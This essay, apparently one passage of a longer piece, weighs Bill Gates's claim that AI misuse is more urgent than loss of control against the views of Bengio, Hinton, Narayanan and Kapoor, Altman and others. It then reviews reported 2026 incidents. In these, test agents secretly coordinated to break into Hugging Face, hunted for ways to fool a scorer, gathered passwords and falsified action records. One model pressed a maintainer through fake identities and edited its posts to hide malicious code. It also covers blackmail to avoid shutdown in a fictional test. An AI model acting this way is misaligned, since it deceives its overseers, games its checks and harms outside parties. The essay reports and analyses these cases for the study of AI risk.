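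Gates's point about timing also doesn't fit gradual loss of control well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many systems involved and no single defining event, so it has no arrival date to compare with the date of a cyberattack. The worst effects could be decades away even if companies are already making the decisions that lead to them. The paper concludes that much of the remedy would lie outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met. Taxing AI and reserving some work for humans, both of which Gates has discussed, might help more here than anything he proposes against malicious people.

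### What Bengio and Hinton say about misuse

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun for work that made modern AI possible. Bengio and Hinton now warn about loss of control, but neither dismisses the danger of misuse.

In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three catastrophic dangers: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. He gave nearly the same list on 23 September 2026 in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He put misuse first, with terrorists as his example, but did not say that the order was a ranking. He also called the dangers "real and imminent". This need not contradict "years away", because he was describing the dangers of AI in general and did not give a date for an irreversible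 loss of control.

Bengio's other remarks that month gave more weight to the danger from AI systems themselves. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he considers autonomous agents the central threat. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called the recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. Gates could accept that description and still think that actual loss of control is years away, since a preview comes before the event.

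Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio had felt "desperate" three years earlier, when he had no idea how to fix the problem, but had since become more optimistic because of his own research. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that models what is true instead of pursuing goals in the world. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars. His optimism in January and alarm in September are compatible if he thinks a solution exists but the leading companies are not using it. He has a professional stake in the idea that their training methods are at fault, since LawZero is developing an alternative. That is a reason to test his explanation, which other researchers can do.

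Bengio also says that even a 1 per cent chance of something going very badly wrong is unacceptable to him (80000_Hours, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*). This standard justifies work on loss of control even if it is unlikely. But it would equally justify work on preventing an engineered pandemic, so it can't show which should come first.

Hinton comes close to Gates's view on timing. "There's the risk of bad actors misusing AI, and that's already here," he told Fortune. He has also warned that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. In the interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, published in December 2025, Zhao quotes him as calling the risks from misuse "more urgent". Yet he describes his mission as warning people about AI that becomes smarter than us and no longer needs us. He evidently does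 not think the more urgent danger must get all the attention.

Hinton puts the chance that AI will take over at 10 to 20 per cent, but Fortune quotes him as calling this "a wild guess". The figure is better read as his view that a takeover is unlikely but far from negligible. He compares humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a newsletter, also reports his challenge to name a dumber thing that controls a smarter one. Ministers who direct cleverer scientists are one possible example, but the two are not very far apart in intelligence and live under the same laws.

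### What these authors make of "years away"

The International AI Safety Report broadly supported Gates's view of the present. It found that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at high enough levels to make it possible. A system would have to combine the abilities to evade supervision, carry out long plans and prevent countermeasures. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes, and a setting that gave it enough access to do harm. The report found that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously. The report came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its account of AI's abilities is already somewhat dated.

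But the report said that, despite the uncertainty, managing loss of control could require substantial advance preparation. Hinton made the same point in 2024. He said that AI systems might become more intelligent than us and decide to take over, and that "we need to worry now about how we prevent that happening" (Fortune, 2024). Neither was answering Gates, but on both views, if prevention takes years, people have to start before the danger arrives.

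Uncertainty about the date strengthens this argument. Suppose that a reliable way to control very capable AI would take eight years to develop, and that such AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between five and fifteen years from now. The average arrival time is ten years, but even if work starts today, there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI arrives before the method is ready. If work starts in three years, the chance doubles to 60 per cent, even though the danger is at least five years away today.

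A reasonable person could still prefer to wait, because early work may be wasted. Researchers who studied the control of AI in 2010 did not know that the leading systems would be language models, and researchers in 2030 will have better tools and real failures to learn from. This is a good reason not to devote all resources now to detailed solutions for machines that do not exist. It is a weaker reason to delay training researchers, setting up inspections or negotiating treaties, which take years whatever form the machines take. The International Atomic Energy Agency, Gates's model for a global AI body, was founded in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima.

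## The case that both warnings are exaggerated

Some people think Gates worries too much about both dangers, though for different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to change society slowly enough for people to adapt. President Trump calls fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Tapper cited Sam Altman against Gates, but Altman has named loss of control as one of two outcomes the world must avoid. Oren Etzioni, who answered Gates most directly, accepts his account of the dangers but rejects several of his remedies.

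### AI as a normal technology

The most careful version of the case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI as a powerful tool and not as something "akin to a separate species". They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is minor.

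The essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a technology from its spread. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Invention can go quickly while diffusion takes decades, because firms have to check the tool, train their staff and change how they work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

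In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to AI's dangers. They argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, which leaves many chances to intervene in between. For example, a request for a model to write a reminder about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether it comes from a business or a thief, but the victim's bank can hold a large payment to a new account. Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, which means adapting quickly to unforeseen harms instead of trying to predict or prevent every harm.

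Narayanan and Kapoor were blunter about loss of control. Developers can try to give an AI system the right aims, or they can limit what it can reach and do, regardless of its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control the second way "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They also doubted that an AI system could escape such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the system. However clever it became, it would still need somebody to give it a password, a budget or a factory. The title of Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), sums up this argument. The interview came out two days before Gates spoke to CNN.

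### Does slow adoption make people safer?

Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect gradual change in hospitals and law firms, but not a good reason to worry less about misuse. Criminals can start using AI without the approvals, training and new contracts that a hospital needs before it can rely on it. If attackers adopt a new model in weeks and their victims take years, slow diffusion leaves the victims exposed for longer. Gates made a similar complaint in his August essay.

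Attackers face some obstacles too. A thief has to launder the money, and a terrorist has to succeed in a laboratory, where most beginners with AI failed in the 2025 trial. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against Gates's figure of a billion deaths than against his forecast of cyberattacks. They predicted that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". That prediction has held up poorly in computer security, where Swiss, Italian and British agencies were describing AI-assisted break-ins by November 2026.

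The break-in at Hugging Face is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing, before anyone had deployed the system in the ordinary sense. They could reply that running an agent on a machine with internet access is already a kind of deployment, and that a better-built test environment would have contained it. Both replies are fair, but if control takes no breakthrough and isn't particularly hard, it is surprising that one of the richest AI companies failed at it.

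Altman reached nearly the opposite conclusion from theirs about where to focus. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman thinks the industry's older safety rules dealt mainly with releasing finished models, and that attention now has to shift to the development stage. OpenAI has begun writing a *safety case*, an explicit argument that a step is safe enough to take, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

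Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This matters for control because people have to enforce the limits placed on an AI system from outside. A system far better at persuasion could talk an employee into handing over a password.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and a colleague announced a non-profit research laboratory called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that society will change at the speed of people and organisations, not of the models. They have changed their view of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it and thought the field was nowhere close to it. Now they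 say they take it seriously, and they plan to test for it regularly.

Kapoor and colleagues have changed what they watch more than what they believe. They think AI has advanced quickly on tasks where success is easy to check and much less on open-ended ones, such as deciding which research question is worth asking. In their first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. That result came out in July, and AI has improved since. Altman said in September that he expected OpenAI's next model, Astra, to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat their test as models improve, so they may find out fairly soon whether AI is catching up on open-ended tasks.

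They also sound less dismissive about control. They now call alignment one part of a broad set of defences, and want resilience, which they consider the most neglected part, to become central. This is compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025, but it doesn't imply that the problem is easy.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Gates most sharply about open-weight models. Gates wants to stop people from removing the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would prepare banks, hospitals and software companies for criminals having them. This alternative plan for dealing with misuse makes sense only if misuse is a real danger.

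A 2026 rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, suggests that their original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The rebuttal's author admits to wanting this too. That may explain why the essay is widely read, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

### Earlier technologies and earlier alarms

Gates thinks AI differs from electricity and the internet. In CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*, he said that nearly everyone begins by asking whether AI is "just like the technologies of the past". His reason for thinking it is different is that AI can for the first time "replace and exceed human cognition", as he put it in his August essay. He also pointed out that personal computers took 20 years to change how people worked.

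This reply is strong on jobs, because people displaced by earlier machines could move to work that needed thinking, and they may have nowhere to go if machines do that too. It is weaker on speed, because licences and clinical trials still take time however well a machine thinks. Gates would need to show that AI can also remove the delays, for instance by doing the work of the people who install and check new software. It can probably remove some of them, but people would still have to vote to change a law.

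The comparison is also less reassuring than people expect. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, writes that Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a technology in the line of electricity, the car and the internet. Societies needed driving tests, seat belts, insurance and speed limits to absorb the car, and they adopted many of these only after a great many people had died. Someone who expects AI to follow the same path has a reason to want rules early.

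Another argument for calm is that earlier alarms came to nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened. They also cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote in 2021 about what 2026 would look like. They say his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but that he got its effects on society mostly wrong, as he has conceded. If that pattern holds, people who warn about AI may correctly predict what the models can do but still be wrong about the damage.

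*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise for ever. Valentine proposes that people seriously reconsider their worries if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same, rather than stop worrying in 2025. He admits that he cannot define "the same" precisely.

How much a period without catastrophe counts against a forecaster depends on what they predicted. If a forecaster correctly gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe every year for ten years, there is still a 35 per cent chance that nothing happens in that decade (0.9¹⁰), so ten quiet years are only mild evidence against the forecast. If the forecaster had said 50 per cent every year, a quiet decade would have had a chance of about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰), and people would be right to stop listening to the forecaster.

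We also can't infer much from false alarms about weak models when judging strong ones, which may be able to do harm that weak ones could not. Gates made the opposite mistake, expecting the first signs of lost control to come much later than they did. This record is a good reason to distrust specific predictions of timing, including "years away", but it gives us little reason to think that the danger will never come.

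### Altman on "doomerism"

At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September 2026, Altman told Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that OpenAI wanted to avoid both "the trap of blind optimism" and "doomerism" (Axios, 2026). Shortening this to "the trap of doomerism" misplaces the word "trap" and omits the warning about blind optimism. In an interview at the same event, Altman said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and called for great caution.

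Altman went further in mid-September. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, reports that he most feared humans losing control of AI, which he called "unacceptable", and one person, company or country using AI to gain enormous power. He did not list criminals or terrorists. So if Altman disagrees with Gates, it is by giving more weight to loss of control. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

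Altman does play down some harms. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, quotes him saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. People already accept this trade-off with cars, and it may be sensible for harms that are limited and can be repaired. It can't apply to permanently losing control of AI, which Altman himself says is unacceptable. The trade-off is also easier for him to propose when other people will bear much of the harm and OpenAI will collect much of the revenue.

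### Trump, self-governance and China

Trump is the most dismissive. On 14 September he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" on Truth Social, his social network, referring to the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world, with robots marching into cities. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared this to warnings about climate change, which he has dismissed despite scientific evidence. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

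These statements are hard to reconcile. A hoax would not require a guardrail, and the companies are not really governing themselves if the president is the guardrail. His administration has also asked companies to let the government evaluate models before a wide release. More importantly for Gates's claim, marching robots are a version of loss of control, so someone could agree with Trump about the robots and still fear a gang with an AI model that finds software flaws. Pinker (2026) allows for such a view in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by distinguishing AI safety from AI doom.

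There is a better case for self-governance than the one in Trump's posts. Companies understand their own systems better than officials do, a company whose agents hack strangers will lose customers, and rules written for this year's models may not suit next year's. Trump also argues that the United States must keep its lead over China (Mwanza, 2026, *President Trump Declares AI Concerns a 'Hoax'*), and regulation could slow American companies down.

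But the need to stay ahead also makes self-governance unreliable. A company that spends three extra months on safety tests gives its rivals three months to catch up, so even a company that wants to be careful has a reason to hurry. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump asked that day why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. One reason is that a rule that binds everyone lets each of them be careful without falling behind. They may also have a less admirable motive, since a large company can afford the paperwork more easily than a small competitor.

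The argument about China is right that American rules don't bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models anyone can download, but an American lead doesn't necessarily make Americans safe. A lead doesn't stop a criminal from using an American model, and it helps against loss of control only if the leading companies use some of that lead to work on safety. Altman, who has as much to lose to Chinese competitors as anyone, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Gates publicly disagreed with the president in Bloomberg's *Bill Gates Says Trump Is Wrong to Hold Out Against AI Safeguards* (2026).

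### Warnings as a distraction

Critics from a different political direction distrust the people giving the warnings. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the chief executives' apocalyptic talk misdirection, because they describe a terrible danger as if they were bystanders and somebody else should prevent it. He also calls the argument about China a canard. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out the harms of data centres and AI weapons. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, considers even the word "normal" to be rhetoric that people should resist.

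Barrett's account of the executives is the reverse of Gates's. Gates said in August that they were hiding their fears to protect their fundraising. Within three weeks Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were publicly calling for slower progress, so his complaint was soon out of date. Either motive would be a reason to discount what executives say about AI, but not to dismiss a break-in that investigators can examine. Lennard's point about attention is a reason to worry about more than Gates's two dangers, but it doesn't show that either is small.

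### Etzioni's reply to Gates

ABC News asked Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, about Gates's August essay on the day Gates published it. Etzioni also wrote the GeekWire column in which he agreed with Gates's diagnosis but rejected his prescription, so the two replies don't independently support each other. He was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Gates's Microsoft co-founder funded.

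Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, reports three objections, all to proposed remedies. Etzioni could accept a tax on robots that replace workers, but not one on *tokens*, the small pieces of text by which companies measure and bill AI use. He compared a token tax to "taxing keystrokes on a typewriter", because it measures effort and not lost jobs. This is a good objection if the aim is to protect workers, since a scientist who uses AI to study malaria might pay more than a firm that uses it to replace a receptionist. It matters less if the aim is to raise money for people who lose their jobs, which Gates also wanted.

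Etzioni's second objection is that slowing down could let adversaries overtake the United States, and that taxing American tokens might push customers towards Chinese models. A government could partly address this by taxing the sale of any AI service to its residents, wherever the model comes from. It would still struggle to tax someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

He also thinks the United States should use its existing agencies instead of creating new ones, and that waiting for new bodies contradicts Gates's own statement that "we do not have the luxury of moving slowly". But Gates can consistently want governments to move fast and AI to move slowly. Existing agencies are a sensible choice for much misuse, since bank regulators already know about fraud and health agencies about outbreaks, but no agency has comparable experience with an AI system that resists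 correction.

Etzioni told ABC News that it was not too late to deal with the problems AI is creating, but that "it may well be too late three years from now". He did not tell the network that Gates had exaggerated either danger.

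## Is loss of control years away? The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Nobody can check Gates's forecast directly for some years. The nearest evidence is a series of control incidents, most of them in the summer of 2026. People stopped the agents every time, so the incidents are consistent with an irreversible loss of control being years off. How strongly they support the forecast depends on how much had to go right for people to regain control, and whether it would go right again with stronger models.

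### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw and would fail if they did anything else. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. It had left off many of the safeguards it puts on its customers' models because it wanted to see what the models could do.

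The test's makers had unintentionally included many impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. In less than a week about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

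The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had found each one. They hoped to learn how to fool the scorer from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. Earlier signs had appeared during training, where agents had been leaving one another notes since 12 May. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled the security response in July did not know what it meant. When they rebuilt the package store after an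 outage, they wiped the agents' message board without realising it was important, and agents had made a new one by 8 July.

This was a control incident rather than a loss of control, because OpenAI could end the runs as soon as it understood what was happening. But the victim noticed before OpenAI did, and the ability to shut a system down is of little use to operators who don't know they need to.

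Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether incidents like this were stunts to show off powerful products. That is hard to believe here, because Hugging Face disclosed the incident five days before OpenAI admitted involvement, and OpenAI then delayed its own research at considerable cost.

There are better reasons to be cautious about the details. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR admits it can't rule out that the model misled them. One of the three investigators was Ryan Greenblatt, whose podcast appearance had already alarmed Gates.

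### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Britain's AISI ran its test later that month, asking agents to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

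Most of the 122 runs went as planned. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3 per cent). The other five models tested never did. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

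The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff first noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. They shut down every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance kept the behaviour from succeeding.

AISI's mistakes explain some of this. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had forbidden it to deceive strangers, but a human security tester would hardly need to be told not to.

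### What happened when AISI replayed the test

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The episode would be much less worrying if the model had good reason to think they were. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI and published the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* twelve days after Gates's interview.

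An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 had written just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and restarted the task in a simulation where it could not hurt anyone. With about four such additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked. With sixteen additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed.

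They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs. This is partly encouraging, because an outright prohibition stopped the model in most runs, which sixteen pieces of evidence had not done. Such a prohibition would also normally appear in the operator's instructions, where a model might give it more weight. But a prohibition that fails 12 per cent of the time is poor protection for anyone running hundreds of agents, and operators can't prohibit actions they haven't anticipated.

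The model's reasons were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI character because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use them. Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence fits "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. This makes the model harder to supervise, because a monitor that reads its written reasoning may let an attack through if the model has written that the victim does not exist.

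Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. This mismatch between what models said and did depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models.

The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test, and models that reason this way generally don't attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the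 replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

If newer models keep getting better at spotting tests, people who believe loss of control is years away will have to rely increasingly on other evidence, such as records of what models do in ordinary work.

### Small trespasses

Anthropic published some evidence of that kind on 9 October, two days before Gates spoke to CNN. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the company's own use of Claude as well as tests. In some cases Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. In others it obtained data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token, got around the limits on its own browsing tool, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies.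 Anthropic left out many details, including the names of the organisations, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports on the false police tip that The Express Tribune linked to in its story on Gates. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip in July to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. The police called the two months that Anthropic took to find and report it "unacceptable".

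Anthropic says that these actions had minimal effect and were far less serious than the summer's break-ins, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The cases are minor, and they support Gates if the question is how much damage AI systems do by themselves today. They also weaken a common defence of the models, that they overstep only on impossible hacking puzzles with the safeguards off, because a website that charges for its data is an ordinary obstacle.

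Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models during tests in which a partner company had mistakenly connected them to the internet and told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four cases. A rate of four in 481 million would understate how often models do this when they can, because most of the agents in those records had no way to reach anybody. Mythos 5 did have a way, and it overstepped in a fifth of its runs.

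### Blackmail in a fictional company

Nobody told the agents in these incidents that they were about to be replaced, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether a model would resist. Anthropic had tested that in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an experiment with sixteen leading models from several developers. Each model managed a fictional company's email and learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

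Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Explicit instructions against such behaviour cut the rate from 96 to 37 per cent. When nobody planned to replace the model and the company's aims matched its own, no model blackmailed anyone.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said it thought the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test. This is evidence against the criticism that the model may have been simply continuing a story in which the researchers had made blackmail almost the only way out. If it had been playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect more blackmail in the runs where it said it was in a test. Still, the experiment measures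 what models do when somebody has set up a situation that rewards bad behaviour, not how often that happens in an office.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely on this test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026). In experiments on older models, Kutasov and colleagues cut misbehaviour on such dilemmas to about zero by training a model to advise people on ethical problems. This is real progress within a year. But they also found that training on cases very like the test improved the score on that test without improving the results of separate audits. Haiku 4.5, the first Claude model with a perfect score on blackmail, also sent a false murder tip to the police.

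### Zeal for the task or resistance to limits

AISI and METR both explain the incidents mainly by the tasks the agents were given. Everything the agents wrote and did was directed at a flag or a good score, and they treated rules and strangers' property as obstacles. On this account, nothing in their conduct suggests a wish to be free of people. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) add some support in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They gave four leading models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, where a system that resented human control would have had an obvious chance to sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case of sabotage.

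If zeal is the whole explanation, the remedies are fairly clear. Developers can give agents solvable tasks, tell them what is off limits, and reward them for reporting that they are stuck. OpenAI is already changing its training along these lines.

But some of what happened at OpenAI doesn't fit this account well. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. That looks like the pursuit of instrumental goals that Bengio warns about.

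The self-sacrifice may have a mundane explanation. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work in teams, and it thinks the habit carried over to agents that should have been working alone. A few agents read the message board, called the attack unethical in their written reasoning, and left. Another hesitated over attacking an unrelated company, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

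The two accounts differ more in tone than in implications. An agent that breaks into a company to raise its score is not hostile to its operators, but if they stood between it and the score, it might treat them as it treated Hugging Face. The agents' actions in July show that a strong enough commitment to a narrow task can produce deception, theft and a search for more access, without any general desire for power. It is still uncertain whether the same commitment would lead an agent to fight a shutdown. Several models did so in a fictional scenario in 2025, but no agent in the 2026 incidents is known to have tried.

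### How far the agents were from escaping for good

The International AI Safety Report considers three abilities necessary for loss of control: evading supervision, carrying out long plans, and preventing countermeasures. The summer's agents had some skill at the first two but showed almost none at the third.

OpenAI's agents kept up joint projects for days, which is a long time by the standards of 2025. But they also got in each other's way, and the whole campaign was based on a mistake about how OpenAI would score them. A mistake of that size would probably ruin an attempt at lasting escape, which would have to continue for months while people looked for the agents.

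The agents evaded supervision for weeks, mainly because nobody was monitoring them. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company says its present system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

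These figures are the best support the incidents offer for Gates's claim, since they suggest that existing precautions would have prevented the worst of it. But they come from OpenAI, which was explaining its own failure and had improved its monitoring knowing what to look for. The monitoring worked in hindsight because the agents wrote quite openly about cheating, and it would work less well against Mythos 5's excuses. METR found that some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their actions, and that this happened in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications were all small and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people, but investigators depend on the same records.

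The agents stopped when OpenAI and AISI ended the runs, and OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the main model. OpenAI's account describes no attempt by the agents to copy themselves elsewhere or to keep running. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came closest to undoing a countermeasure, but they seem to have been looking for help with their tasks rather than defending anything.

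Gates is right that these incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control. How reassuring that is depends on whether the remaining safeguards would fail independently. Suppose there are four, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all four fail once in 10,000 attempts (0.1⁴). But if a system that can defeat the first has an even chance of defeating each of the others, all four fail once in 80 (0.1 × 0.5³). The July agents got past the barriers separating them from one another, the block on internet access, Hugging Face's defences and then OpenAI's own. That looks much more like the second case, although the most important barriers, those against resisting shutdown, were never tested.

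OpenAI said on 26 August, the day Gates published his essay, that its models are reaching "a level of capability that could allow for real loss of control". The company has some incentive to describe its models as formidable, but it was also admitting that it had failed to supervise them.

### Why the distance may shrink quickly

Gates's forecast depends as much on the speed of progress as on the current state of the models. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably came from AI helping with the research.

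If the change lasts, it shortens any forecast based on the earlier trend. Suppose models would have needed four more years at the old pace to become able to escape control permanently. At twice the pace, they need two. If the pace doubles again after one year, they need only a year and a half, because the first year covers half the distance and the next six months cover the rest. Gates does not indicate in the interview whether his "years" allow for accelerating progress.

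METR's estimate has two weaknesses as evidence about control. Outsiders cannot check it properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The estimate is also about well-specified tasks, where success is easy to recognise, such as finding a way into a server. AI may be improving more slowly at staying hidden for a year while people search for it, which is not that kind of task. When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, it said that it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do.

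Two of DeepMind's co-founders have predicted when AI will match people's general abilities. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, or between about October 2028 and October 2029, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. His standard is demanding. One test he has proposed is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

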